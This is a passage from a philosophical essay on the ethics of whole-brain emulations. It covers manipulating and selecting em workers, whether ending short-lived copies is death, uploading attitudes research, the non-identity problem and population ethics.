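Bradley and Saad illustrate this with the story of Emma, the emulation blended from thousands of scans. When Emma has an unwanted thought, the company makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear, and repeats this until she stops having it. It erases her memory after bad choices and tries again. Eventually she holds the company's values deeply, and they feel authentic to her. The company also gives her an aversion to reflecting on her values. Bradley and Saad consider this brainwashing, and add that the company stunts her by limiting her abilities for reasons that don't benefit her.

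For a copy of Ruth, this would mean feeling dread at every thought of its daughter until the thoughts stopped. Suppose the engineers spoil 200 copies before they get a good one, then run 10,000 contented copies of that version. This doesn't help the 200. Bradley and Saad point out that you can't make up for stealing from someone by giving a generous gift to a stranger.

A more skilful firm might make the change painlessly and at the first attempt, but it would still have taken away, for its own profit, something the copy cared about. Bales gives the example of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. He may do wrong even if she ends up no worse off. The firm has less excuse than the husband, who was thinking of his wife's health.

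Losing an interest also makes it harder to refuse work. People refuse overtime because they have somewhere else to be, and they leave jobs because they want a different life. If a firm removes an em's other interests one at a time, it can leave the em's right to quit in place and be fairly confident that the em will never use it.

The adjusted copies are probably glad about the change, as the firm will say, but their gladness is very weak evidence that the change was acceptable. The engineers were aiming to make them glad, and they would be just as glad if the adjustment had been a terrible wrong. Their consent afterwards is weak evidence for the same reason, as it was with Emma. Bradley and Saad also think that consent to such treatment needs unusually strong evidence, much as doctors need more assurance from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient who wants routine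 treatment.

None of this rules out every adjustment. A smoker who takes a pill to stop craving cigarettes is changing their own desires, and few people see anything wrong with it. A copy of Ruth might likewise ask for relief from unbearable homesickness. If the copy understood the change and had a decent alternative, the change would be hard to object to.

One problem with altering a copy so that it stops missing its daughter is that it would no longer want its old feelings back. A firm could make the change wear off every few months, so that the copy misses her again when it decides whether to renew the change. But the firm might prefer not to offer this choice, because some copies would refuse.

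### Editing the file before anyone wakes up

The firm has a cleverer defence if it edits the file while the em is paused and only then starts the 10,000 copies. No running em loses anything, and the human Ruth still has lunch with her daughter on Sundays. Each copy has lacked an interest in family from its first moment, so the firm could argue that each is a person designed from scratch, as Petersen requires.

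If the copies are continuations of Ruth, it isn't. Pausing an em is then like putting it to sleep, and it would be no better for the dean to hypnotise Beth in her sleep than while she was awake.

If each copy is a new person, the defence is stronger. Nobody had the desire and then lost it, and the firm can add that these copies would otherwise never have existed. But the new person is still very unlike the laundry-lover. It remembers its daughter's birth and loving her, but now feels nothing for her. Almost everything in its mind comes from a woman who would have been horrified by the edit. The firm has kept the parts of Ruth's freely formed character that make money and removed the rest, so it can't use her free upbringing as evidence that the copy's values are its own.

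There is also a practical reason to reject the defence. If editing a paused file counted as designing someone from scratch, any firm could evade a ban on brainwashing by pausing the em first. Petersen himself warns that people who could make willing servants would have a strong motive to justify it, and that they should allow a wide margin for error to correct for this. Treating a paused em as an existing person seems like the sort of margin he had in mind.

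### Running only the willing hours

A firm can get much the same result without editing anything, by restarting an em from a rested backup, as the hospital did with its surgeon. The company in Bradley and Saad's story does this to Emma and tests which of her states suit which tasks. For a lot of office work, she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

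Suppose tests on a few copies of Ruth show that she works happily for about sixty hours after a holiday, then starts to have doubts, and almost always asks to leave by hour 200. The firm runs each of its 10,000 copies for fifty hours, erases it, and starts again from the backup. Each round produces

10,000 × 50 = 500,000 hours of work,

and nobody ever asks to leave. If the firm had let the same copies continue, nearly all of them would have quit within 200 hours. The perfect record shows only that the firm is good at choosing when to stop.

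Still, a copy thirty hours into its run really wants to be there, and nobody has tampered with its desires. We also don't normally discount a person's willingness because it won't last. Someone who volunteers at a festival for a weekend might hate doing it for a year, but the organisers do nothing wrong by accepting their help for the weekend.

But the volunteer goes home on Monday and decides what to do next. The firm erases Ruth's copies at hour fifty partly because of what they would decide later. They are free to leave and to form other values, but they don't live long enough to want to leave or to benefit from that freedom. If the firm let each copy retire after fifty hours, or go on with a life of its own, this part of the objection would mostly disappear, and the arrangement would be closer to a short contract.

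The other problem is that the copies think they have just come back from a holiday, when the holiday happened once, to the em in the backup. If nobody tells them otherwise, they may also expect to go home at the end of the week. The firm could tell each copy at the start that it will run for fifty hours, and that its predecessors usually wanted to leave by hour 200. If the copy is still keen, its willingness counts for much more. If the news would ruin its enthusiasm, the firm has been relying on the copy's ignorance and can hardly call its workers willing.

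### Choosing people who won't complain

Selection is the easiest of these methods to defend, but it matters which trait the firm selects for. Suppose Ruth loves her work and would resign if the firm cheated her, while her colleague Colin likes the work well enough but hates conflict and would put up with almost anything. The two look equally contented as long as the firm treats people decently, but a firm that wanted to be free to mistreat its workers would copy Colin.

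Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humanlike*, argues that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should be both able and inclined to rebel if mistreated. His argument is about designing such beings, but a firm could produce a workforce with no inclination to rebel just by choosing whom to scan. The firm would not have changed Colin at all by choosing him. His meekness alone also doesn't make copying him a wrong to him, since meek people have as much right to a job as anyone.

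The damage comes from copying only people like him. In an ordinary office of a hundred people, perhaps five will complain about an unfair rule, and the other ninety-five will benefit when the firm drops it. In an office of 10,000 Colins, nobody will complain. If most firms hire this way, ems who do stand up for themselves will struggle to find work, and the Colins will lose the colleagues who used to protect them.

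Another worry, which Petersen considers, is that willing servants would teach us to expect the same service from everybody. He replies that people know tastes differ, since nobody concludes from some people liking haggis that everyone does. In the earlier paper, he adds that we would be unlikely to confuse a laundry robot with a human, since it might look like a large bin. Neither reply works well for ems. They talk and act just like humans, and a customer who has only dealt with Colins has little reason to suspect that other ems would mind the work.

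A firm that really wanted people who love the work could look at how candidates behaved in worse jobs. If Ruth once walked out on an employer who mistreated her, that would be good reason to believe her copies stay because they want to.

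## Whether it would be wrong to live as an emulation

Suppose one of Ruth's copies has a decent employer and every right an em could want, and still chooses the work. Nobody is wronging it, but it might be doing something wrong itself. Every morning it makes a few spurs to do the dull parts of its job, and lets them end in the evening. It spends most of its waking life at work, and its copies compete with other actuaries for the same pay. Some people would add that Ruth should never have let anyone turn her into software.

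An em that makes or ends a spur acts as its maker and owes it whatever a firm would. But the spur shares all the em's memories up to the morning it was made, so the usual rules about killing may seem not to apply.

### Forgetting a day, or dying at the end of it

Hanson expects ems not to think of a spur's end as a death. In the online summary of *The Age of Em*, he writes that they would see a copy who ends after a short task as "a part of them they choose not to remember". He and Fitch discussed the example of a trip to the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences. Humans who do something tedious at least learn a little from it. Learning would have a greater downside for ems, so an em might send a spur, which could report back before it ended.

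This is a prediction about what ems will believe, and it's probably right. As Slate Star Codex points out, the ems who think this way are the ones who will volunteer to be copied for short tasks, so their opinion is poor evidence about whether a spur dies. Ems who think they are dying and accept it would also get the firm's work done, and a reader of Overcoming Bias noted that selection might just as well favour them, as it has favoured honeybees and ants that sacrifice themselves.

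Hanson also argued that these ems would be right in a 2016 post, "Is Forgotten Party Death?" Suppose you take a drug that makes you forget tonight's party. Hardly anyone would say that somebody dies when the party ends. Hanson then connects the party to the spur with an intermediate case, in which an em goes into storage, a copy of it does some work and ends, and the em wakes up with no memory of the work. If this case is no worse than forgetting the party, and ending an ordinary spur is no worse than this case, then nobody dies when a spur ends.

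The engineer who writes the blog Nintil replied that the intermediate case differs from the party because someone who forgets a party still has the same brain that was there. In the intermediate case, the em that did the work is gone, and the em that wakes up is the one that slept through the day.

This reply is good for humans but weaker for ems. Suppose an em works from nine to five, and an operator then restores it to its nine o'clock state on the same machine. That looks like a very thorough version of the drug. Now suppose the operator leaves the em paused at nine, runs a copy on the machine next door, and erases the copy at five. In both cases the computers do the same calculations, and an em with the same memories carries on afterwards. If the first case is only forgetting, it's hard to see how using a different machine could make the second a death.

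The argument could also support the opposite conclusion. The reader who mentioned honeybees pointed out that ordinary amnesia doesn't return a brain to an earlier state. Someone who was halfway through a sentence when the drug took effect doesn't finish the sentence when it wears off. A drug that did restore the earlier state would need to keep a complete copy of the earlier brain inside the person's head, which would make the case the same as the spur story. So someone could accept that the two computer cases are alike and conclude that restoring an em from a backup is also a kind of death.

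### What a spur loses

We can ask what a spur loses without settling what counts as death. Doctors already give some patients sedatives that let them talk during a procedure but remember nothing of it later. Imagine a patient who loses eight hours this way, a spur that ends after eight hours, and a murder victim.

The patient loses some memories but has the rest of their life ahead. The murder victim loses all the years they would have had, their plans come to nothing, and their family loses them. The spur seems to be somewhere between the two. In Holden Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, a fictional woman called Alice, who has uploaded herself, says that death is scary because nobody like her would be left, her hopes would go unfulfilled, and the people who care about her would lose her. Hardly any of this happens when an eight-hour spur ends, because the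 em it came from has the same hopes and friends. But unlike the patient, the spur will never experience anything again.

This loss matters more the longer the spur has lived separately. An eight-hour spur of an em with fifty years of memories has about 438,000 hours of memories, and it shares all but the last eight with that em. A copy that has lived apart for ten years may have married, changed its mind about religion, and made friends whose names the other em doesn't know. Ending it against its will would be about as bad as killing someone's identical twin.

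There is no particular hour at which ending a spur stops being forgetting and becomes killing. The length of a spur's life is also only a rough guide, because a spur might fall in love on its first afternoon. It could write a note about this, but the em who read the note wouldn't be in love. Some readers of Overcoming Bias hoped that ems could merge the valuable parts of a spur's experience back into the original. Another replied that this would require understanding the brain far better than Hanson assumes anyone will.

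### The spur that changes its mind

Karnofsky's second sketch is about a temporary copy who doesn't want to end. Somebody with a deadline arranges for a copy to write half of a report, and pays little attention to the explanation. The next morning they wake up in a hotel room and learn on a video call with themselves that they are the copy. The original offers them dinner at their favourite restaurant and says, "You go to sleep, and tomorrow you keep living your life."

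The copy suspects that this is dying. The other one replies that perhaps we all stop existing every night, and a new person wakes up with our memories. The comparison to sleep isn't very good, because the person who wakes up tomorrow will remember today, but nobody will remember the copy's day. Hanson's comparison to a party is closer.

If the copy still refuses, the other one cancels the restaurant, and the copy still ends when it goes to sleep that night. This seems clearly wrong. The copy has the same moral status as the person on the other end of the call, and it is asking to live. Its agreement the day before can't bind it now, for the reasons that applied to Ana's workers. Ending it would still be a killing, though less terrible than most murders because the copy would lose less, since so much of its life would carry on without it.

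In the sketch, the em that made the temporary copy eventually offers it something better. The copy can retire to a slower speed, or stay at normal speed as an identical twin, in which case neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again. The second option is hard on both because they have to divide one job and one set of friends. But an em that isn't prepared to accept that hardship if a temporary copy changes its mind shouldn't make one.

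If the spur understands what will happen, could have stayed, and prefers to end, it's much harder to find anyone who is wronged. Hanson expects ems will usually have a right to suicide. Someone who thinks suicide is always wrong will object to spurs too, but most of the usual reasons against suicide are weaker here because there is no grieving family and the spur probably isn't acting out of despair.

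Fitch described a harder case from the book, in which a plumber makes a hundred copies for the day's jobs and only the one who had the most constructive day continues to exist after that evening. Each of the hundred has the same claim to be the plumber, so it's misleading to talk about an original who sends out helpers. Each also starts the day with about a 1% chance of still existing tomorrow. Any of the ninety-nine who won't continue may object, and the plumber should be ready for that before making them.

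### Storage and slow retirement

An operator can archive a spur instead of erasing it. If someone restarts it later, the spur has lost no more than a patient under anaesthetic, though it wakes up in a changed world. But there may be little reason to restart one spur among billions that were made for routine errands.

Archiving can also be dangerous. According to Hanson, most ems fear having their minds stolen, because a stolen mind can be tortured or enslaved. A paused spur can't protect itself and has to trust whoever holds its file for as long as the file exists. Some spurs might reasonably prefer erasure, so it would be best to ask them.

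Hanson told Fitch that people get indignant when he says a spur ends, but that saying it will retire to a slower speed "really deflates a lot of the objection". He thinks people are too reassured by this, because ems would resent being slowed down. Slow ems would have low status, and everyone else would mostly ignore them. He compares them to ghosts, who are obsessed with the past and not very interesting to talk to.

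The reaction also goes too far for a simpler reason. If the em era lasts two years, a spur that retires to a thousandth of human speed gets about seventeen and a half hours of further life before the era ends. At a millionth of human speed, which is what an extra penny would buy in the earlier example, it gets about one minute, which shouldn't much comfort someone who was horrified by erasing the spur. The spur may get much more if it survives into whatever comes next, but Hanson says the instability of em civilisation limits how long slow retirees can expect to last.

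Slate Star Codex describes another way for poor ems to retire. Thousands of copies pool their savings, and at retirement all of them disappear except one, chosen at random. If a thousand copies each have the $10 that would keep one running at a thousandth of normal speed, their combined $10,000 earns $100 a year at 1%, which pays for one em at full speed.

The lottery doesn't create any extra life. A thousand slow ems would get about seventeen and a half hours each over two years, which adds up to the two years the winner gets. Many ems might still prefer a small chance of two years to the certainty of less than a day. They should be free to take that gamble, but any loser who wants to live should be able to take back its $10 and leave. If ems see ending as a kind of forgetting, few will ask for the money. If most do ask, the lottery won't work, and that would suggest they don't see ending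 that way.

### Duties to oneself

Kant thought people have duties to themselves as well as to others. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he says we mustn't kill ourselves or be servile, and that we should develop our talents. Someone who makes himself a worm, he writes, can't complain when people step on him. He regarded even selling a tooth as partial suicide, so he would presumably have objected to spurs, which are copies made for a short task and then ended or retired.

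A common objection to duties to oneself is that I could release myself from them, and a duty I can cancel whenever I like is hardly a duty. Copying removes part of this problem. Once a spur is running, it is a separate person who can refuse what the other em does to it, so most wrongs between copies would be ordinary wrongs against another person.

Thomas Hill's paper "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) gives a version of the duty that is harder to cancel. It is the source of the deferential wife in Bales's argument. Hill doesn't think that she is servile because she serves her husband. The trouble is that she doesn't understand that her wishes count as much as his, or doesn't care. His argument goes roughly like this:

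1. Morality gives every person certain equal rights.
2. Everyone ought to respect morality.
3. A servile person either doesn't understand their own rights or places too little value on them.
4. So a servile person fails to respect morality, even if nobody else gets hurt.

The wife could give up some of her rights, but only if she first understood that she had them. So it isn't enough for her to say that she doesn't mind.

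On this account, long hours don't make an em servile. Ruth's copy works seventy hours a week because it likes actuarial work. Another em might work twelve hours a day only because it needs the money, and keep quiet when its manager cheats it so that it doesn't lose the job. It keeps its self-respect as long as it knows that the manager has cheated it.

Hanson told Fitch that modern organisations already reward people who conform and do as they're told, and that this would continue among ems. Many people find this depressing, but conforming doesn't make someone servile, since a person can accept a small place in a big company without thinking that the people at the top matter more.

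The danger of servility seems greatest for spurs, the short-lived copies of an em. A spur that says "I'm only the copy, so it doesn't matter what happens to me" may mean that its life will continue through the other em. That belief about survival need not be servile, whether or not it is true. But the spur may mean that the other em counts for more because it's the permanent one. This is the deferential wife's mistake, and the spur has even less excuse for it, because the two ems were the same person that morning.

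An em might also learn this attitude from other copies of the same person. A reader of Overcoming Bias imagined a society where it is taboo for a copy to want a life of its own, and compared a copy that rebelled to someone in feudal Japan who refused to commit ritual suicide. A spur that ended itself out of shame at wanting to live would be servile in Hill's sense, but most of the blame would belong to the ems who taught it to be ashamed.

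Kant's duty to develop our talents raises a different problem. Suppose an em works twelve hours a day and uses another twenty-four hours of spurs. What the spurs learn is lost, so two thirds of the total working hours produce no lasting learning. Still, Kant leaves people a lot of freedom about how to develop their talents, and an em that learns from the other third may be doing better than many humans. It would risk failing in this duty only if it also left all the interesting work to spurs.

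### Making copies that compete with other workers

An em that copies itself adds a worker to the market, which lowers the pay of everyone who does the same job. Suppose there are 10,000 actuaries earning $2 an hour, and that 1% more actuaries means 1% lower pay. If Ruth's em makes one more copy, each of the others loses a fiftieth of a cent per hour. Together they lose

10,000 × $0.0002 = $2 an hour,

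which is exactly what the new copy earns.

This money goes to the employers, who now pay $2 an hour less for the work they were already getting, so the copy isn't taking it as a thief would. Competition generally has this effect. A woman who opens a bakery next to an old one costs the old baker money, but few people think she wrongs him, because he never had a right to be the only baker on the street.

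Parents also create future workers, and people don't usually accuse them of wronging those their children will compete with. This counts against the objection that the woman already exists and needs a living, while Ruth's em created its competitor.

The objection is stronger when workers are close to subsistence. A human baker who loses some trade can usually cut back, but an em that was barely paying for its hardware may have to run more slowly or stop. Ems in that position have a serious complaint about a system that lets this happen, though it's less clear that they have one against Ruth's em, whose single copy cost each of them almost nothing.

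Her em can't say she makes no difference if all her copies decide together to make another 5,000. With the same numbers, everyone's pay falls by about a third, to roughly $1.33 an hour. The first human volunteers can't say it either. If about 1,000 of them are enough to bring wages close to subsistence, as Hanson thinks, each is responsible for a much larger share of the result than an ordinary person who takes a job.

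A volunteer might answer that if they refuse, the firm will scan someone else. This is a bad excuse for helping with a robbery, which is wrong in itself, but it's a better one here. If copying yourself is wrong only because of its effect on wages, and that effect will be the same whatever you do, there isn't much to blame you for.

An em probably has a duty to support a fair limit on copying, and then to obey it. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could stop ems from copying themselves so much that wages collapse, but he thinks it would need a lot of surveillance. An em might reasonably oppose the limit because it fears the surveillance, but opposing it only because its own copies are outcompeting others would be much worse.

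People who would rather stay human may also feel pressured to upload. In Karnofsky's first sketch, adventurous people and the terminally ill upload first. Then employers start making job offers conditional on uploading, and parents follow their grown-up children, until nearly everyone has gone. Everyone who uploads has a good reason, but makes it a bit harder for the others to stay. People who bought cars similarly made things harder for those who preferred to walk. We don't usually blame them, though we do expect governments to maintain pavements for people who still walk.

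### The objection that uploading is unnatural

Some people think uploading is wrong, regardless of spurs or wages, because it abandons the human way of living, in which people are born, have bodies and die.

John Stuart Mill's essay "Nature" gives the standard reply to the objection that something is wrong because it is unnatural. If "natural" means everything that happens in the world, uploading is natural too. If it means whatever happens without human interference, medicine and clothes are also unnatural. The critic needs to say which part of nature we should keep, and why.

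One objection to living as an emulation concerns sex and reproduction. In a University of Helsinki press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), the psychologist Michael Laakasuo points out that nobody could biologically have children with a person who had uploaded. He adds that digital copies could multiply by dividing, like amoebas, and sex would become obsolete. But monks and nuns don't have children either, and few people think they wrong anyone by it. And although ems wouldn't need sex to reproduce, Hanson expects them to go on wanting sex and romance.

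Another answer is that uploading is repugnant, and that we should take this seriously even if we can't explain it. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, condemned uploading by openly appealing to disgust. People often notice that something is wrong before they can say why, and most of us would still object to incest if somebody answered all our arguments against it. But people have also felt disgust at interracial marriage, and they were wrong. It would help to know who finds uploading repugnant and what triggers the feeling.

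### Who condemns uploading

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants. Everyone read a story about a scientist who uploads himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

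The researchers compared these answers with participants' scores on several questionnaires. One measured how much they cared about moral purity, for example whether they thought chastity was an important virtue. Another measured their interest in science fiction, and a third measured sexual disgust, with items such as hearing two strangers having sex. The table shows the change in approval, on a seven-point scale, associated with a one-point higher score on each questionnaire.

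| Study | Participants | Purity | Science fiction | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans, online | −0.25 | +0.10 | not reported |
| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | −0.27 | +0.24 | not measured |
| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | −0.27 | +0.29 | −0.20 |
| Study 3 | 303 Finnish students, online | −0.14 | +0.21 | −0.17 |

These effects are consistent but fairly small. In Study 3, a student who scored three points higher on sexual disgust would on average approve of the scientist about half a point less. All three measures together explained only 9% of the differences between students. Participants didn't find the story especially disgusting, with average ratings of 2.7 to 2.9 out of 7 in the pilot and Study 2. Sensitivity to germs and disease made no difference.

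Some other results were inconsistent across studies. Religious people were more likely to condemn the scientist in the American sample, but this effect disappeared in Finland once the researchers accounted for moral attitudes. Concerns about fairness, authority and harm each mattered in one or two studies and then failed to replicate, and Laakasuo and colleagues think they were probably flukes. With twelve variables in one analysis, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will look significant by chance alone.

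In Study 2, people who were more afraid of death were more likely to approve of uploading, though this effect was no longer significant in the study's final analysis. Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide approved of uploading more, and infer that participants didn't see uploading as suicide. This is doubtful because they describe a suicide scale on which higher scores mean more approval of suicide. If they used it that way, people who condemn suicide approved of uploading less. The association also disappeared once they accounted for moral attitudes.

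The researchers also varied the story. In Study 1, the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In Study 2, his heart either stopped or kept beating, and the story either described how he felt afterwards or didn't. None of these changes made a detectable difference, which suggests that people object to moving a mind wherever it goes. But each version of Study 1 had about forty people, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

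In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), Laakasuo says that his team has repeated the sexual disgust result "over and over again" but "cannot make heads or tails" of why it happens. A later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, surveyed 1,007 people. Those least likely to approve of uploading believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own lives mattered.

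These findings don't justify dismissing the critics as squeamish. The same studies link approval to reading science fiction and, less reliably, to fear of death, and neither is a good reason to think uploading is all right. If we dismiss the critics because of where their opinions come from, we have to dismiss the enthusiasts as well. An opinion can also be correct whatever caused it. Someone who believes in souls may have a coherent argument against uploading, and the way to answer it is to discuss whether souls exist.

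The findings matter most for people like Kass, who treat repugnance as evidence in itself. If disgust at uploading were a response to some hidden harm, it would be odd for it to depend on how someone feels about overhearing strangers have sex. Kass could reply that squeamish people are better at noticing the harm, but he would need to explain why.

The studies also provide very little evidence of how people would judge life in Hanson's world. Participants read about a scientist who uploads himself once, for his own reasons, and has no employer and no spurs. People who see nothing wrong with that might still be appalled by an em that erases a spur that is asking to live.

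## Whether lives worth living would justify creating them

Even if ems live short, hard lives, their makers can ask whether the ems would rather never have existed. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson predicts that they wouldn't, writing, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." He expects them to feel more grateful to exist than people do today, because most remember agreeing in advance to the purpose they serve. Most also remember plenty of recent leisure and a long run of successes.

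This is probably the best thing anyone can say for making them. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Most ems have lives worth living, with more good in them than bad.
2. If nobody had made these ems, they would never have lived at all.
3. So making them isn't worse for them.
4. An act that is worse for nobody isn't wrong.
5. So, if nobody else suffers, making them isn't wrong.

Some people will doubt the first premise, because firms would pick ems for their gladness. That weakens the evidence, but if an em could stop at any time and carries on, that is still some evidence that its life is worth living. A deeper doubt is that a life can be worth continuing without having been worth starting. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that no human life is worth starting, because of the suffering it contains. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human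 Survival* describes this view as an extreme version of a more common pessimism. Anyone who agrees with Benatar will oppose making ems, but must also oppose having babies. Most philosophers who reject the argument attack the fourth premise instead.

### A child sold before conception

In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Gregory Kavka imagines a rich man who offers a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to be his slave. They sign a binding contract and have the child. The child suffers, but has a life worth living.

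Almost everyone thinks the couple have done something outrageous, but it's hard to say how they have harmed the child. Without the contract, they might have had a child at some other time, but that child would almost certainly have come from a different egg and sperm, and so been a different person. This child's only alternative was never to exist. This difficulty is called the non-identity problem, and it arises whenever the act that makes someone's life hard also brings them into existence.

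The problem extends beyond strange contracts to national policy. If a country uses up its resources, its people meet and have children at different times than they otherwise would, so after a couple of centuries nobody alive would have existed without the wasteful policy. By the argument above, the country has not wronged them.

A few philosophers accept this. David Boonin thinks the couple's choice isn't wrong. In his view, it only seems wrong because a low quality of life is usually a sign that someone has made a person worse off, and we forget that Kavka's case is an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* replies that philosophers have kept this distinction clearly in mind for decades and still think the country does wrong. That reply seems fair, since a confusion should go away once someone points it out.

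Even if Boonin is right, he has excused only the couple. The rich man could free the child at any time, and keeping it as a slave is clearly worse for it than freeing it. A firm that makes an em and then refuses to let it leave does what both the couple and the rich man do, so at most it has an excuse for making the em.

### Creating someone as a mere means

Kavka's answer adapts Kant's rule against using people merely as a means so that it also forbids *creating* someone merely as a means, even if their life is worth living. The couple broke this rule because they wanted the child only for the $50,000.

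A lot depends on what "merely" means. If it refers to the maker's motive, every firm that makes ems for profit wrongs them, however well it treats them. That looks too strict, because a couple who have a baby mainly to please the grandparents would also wrong the child, even if they bring it up well.

Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, offer a better reading, in which you treat someone as a mere means when you disregard their claims on you, whatever your purpose. You can do this without making them worse off. In an example they take from the philosopher James Woodward, a prejudiced airline refuses to carry a passenger, and the plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved the passenger's life, but it was still a wrong. The victim also doesn't have to exist at the time of the act. In law, someone who carelessly poisons a water supply is liable to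 the people it injures, including any who weren't yet alive.

Parfit objected that people who are glad to exist have in effect waived their claims. Similarly, we assume that an unconscious patient would agree to heart surgery, and we don't say the surgeon violated the patient's rights. Hurley and Weinberg answer that gladness after the event shows only that the victim is better off existing, given the wrong, and does not amount to permission. The surgeon is also a poor model for the firm, because surgery is for the patient's own good, while enslavement does not benefit the slave.

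One could also resist Parfit by denying that the makers have given the ems anything. Velleman, in *Beyond Price*, argues that life is not a gift, and concludes that it is wrong to conceive a child who will be cut off from half of its ancestry. Many people will reject this conclusion, which would count against anonymous sperm donation. But he seems right that gratitude for existing is a strange basis for a debt, because nobody existed beforehand to receive the gift.

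Appealing to rights can also condemn too many cases. Suppose a couple who are slaves with no hope of escape decide to have a child, who will also be a slave. If everyone has a right not to be born into slavery, this couple violate it just as Kavka's couple do, yet hardly anyone would condemn them. The philosopher Hallie Liberto explains the difference by arguing that only Kavka's couple exploit their child. An em that barely covers its costs and makes a copy with the same prospects resembles the enslaved couple, while a firm that makes the copy, keeps the profit and forbids the copy to quit resembles Kavka's couple.

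An em being glad to exist doesn't excuse a firm that ignores the em's claims. But if the firm respects those claims, an em that is glad to exist has much less reason to complain just because its work is hard and badly paid.

### A copy that could have had a better contract

Kavka's case depends on the fact that a couple who wait a month to conceive will have a different child. Ems are different. Whether a firm starts a copy of Ruth, the happy actuary, with a contract that lets her quit or one that doesn't, it runs the same file on the same machine, so it's natural to say that the same em wakes up. If so, the bad contract is worse for that em than the good one would have been, and the firm can't rely on the second step of the argument.

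Boonin's defence covers only flaws that the person couldn't have existed without, so it doesn't apply to this firm. The philosopher David Heyd goes further. He holds that while it is still up to us whether someone will exist, that person has no moral status in our decision, even if we could easily give the same person a better life. This view would excuse the firm, but it would also seem to excuse parents who could have prevented their child's blindness with a pill before conception and didn't bother, which is very hard to believe.

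The firm's better reply is that, because of competition, it could only create this copy on these terms or create no copy at all. A law that bound every firm would remove this excuse, as with the right to leave.

Such a law would mean fewer lives worth living. Suppose that without it there would be a trillion ems, each with a welfare of 1 on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The law makes labour more expensive, so firms run 10% fewer ems. The remaining 900 billion get better terms, but 100 billion never exist. If only people who exist can have a complaint, the law is clearly good for ems. If we should add up everyone's welfare, it's an improvement only if the remaining ems gain more than a ninth of a point each on average.

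Defenders of creating ems often claim both that it wrongs nobody and that the extra happiness makes the world better, but these claims fit together less well than they seem to. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who thought morality was about how acts affect particular people, was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On his view, the happiness a trillion ems would enjoy is no reason to create them. Someone who thinks it is a reason has to count happiness regardless of whose it is, and must then object to a firm that could have made happier ems with the same resources, even if nobody is worse off.

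### Eight billion people or a trillion emulations

Philosophers who judge outcomes by people's welfare disagree about how to combine it. The total view adds up everyone's welfare. The average view divides that sum by the number of people. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, so an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above that amount.

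This example uses 8 billion humans with a welfare of 80 each, a trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each, and a critical level of 2. The last column is for a world containing both populations.

| View | Humans only | Ems only | Humans and ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 640 billion | 1,000 billion | 1,640 billion |
| Average | 80 | 1 | about 1.6 |
| Critical level of 2 | 624 billion | −1,000 billion | −376 billion |

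Only the total view ranks the ems above the humans, and only once there are more than 640 billion of them. The critical-level view ranks the ems below an empty world. Strikingly, the average view counts against the last column, even though the humans there lose nothing and all the ems are glad to be alive. Grill, in *Sum of Averages*, explains why people still find the average view attractive. A huge total might mean that everybody is doing very well, or just that very many people have lives barely worth living, while a high average gives some indication of how the members of a population are doing.

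Hanson would presumably reject the figure of 1. Ems earn little, but their welfare need not be low, since they have good company, work they love and no illness. In a review of the book, Peter McCluskey wondered whether em wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied with a guess that 10% was typical. McCluskey thinks one could as easily call ems rich people with high living expenses.

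The critical-level verdict is very sensitive to how good the ems' lives are. If their welfare is 3 instead of 1, their score goes from minus a trillion to plus a trillion, which is higher than the humans' score. On the average view, they would still need to be at 80. So for many people who accept a critical level, the question is mostly the factual one of whether life as an em is fairly good or only just better than nothing. A survey of ems couldn't settle this very precisely, since an em at 1 and an em at 3 would both say they were glad to exist.

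### An hour as a whole life

The table also assumes that we know what counts as one life. Suppose a year of an em's experience is worth 10 units of welfare, spread evenly. If one em lives through the year, the critical-level score is 10 − 2 = 8. If 8,760 spurs live through an hour each, and each spur is a person with a life of its own, the score is

10 − 8,760 × 2 = −17,510.

The average falls from 10 to about 0.001, while the total stays at 10. On the total view, therefore, the em world has the same value whether a spur's end is a death or a kind of forgetting, but on the other two views this could determine whether that world is good or terrible.

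Some reasons to care don't depend on any of these formulas. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect cheap copying to produce enormous numbers of mature minds that could live for a long time but are soon erased. If dying young is a serious loss to someone who could have lived long, or is unfair when others do live long, these minds have a strong claim to more time. A person who accepts this can agree that every hour of a spur's life is happy and still think the spur is owed more time.

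### The Repugnant Conclusion and what it costs to avoid it

The total view's preference for the trillion ems is a case of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In the original version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. *Utilitarianism* (2026), a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, traces the idea back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that the ideal population is the one where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible.

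Accepting the conclusion commits you to more than crowding. Suppose that three billion of the trillion ems are slaves, as they would be at today's rate of slavery, and that their lives are so bad that each has a welfare of −100. Then

997 billion × 1 − 3 billion × 100 = 697 billion,

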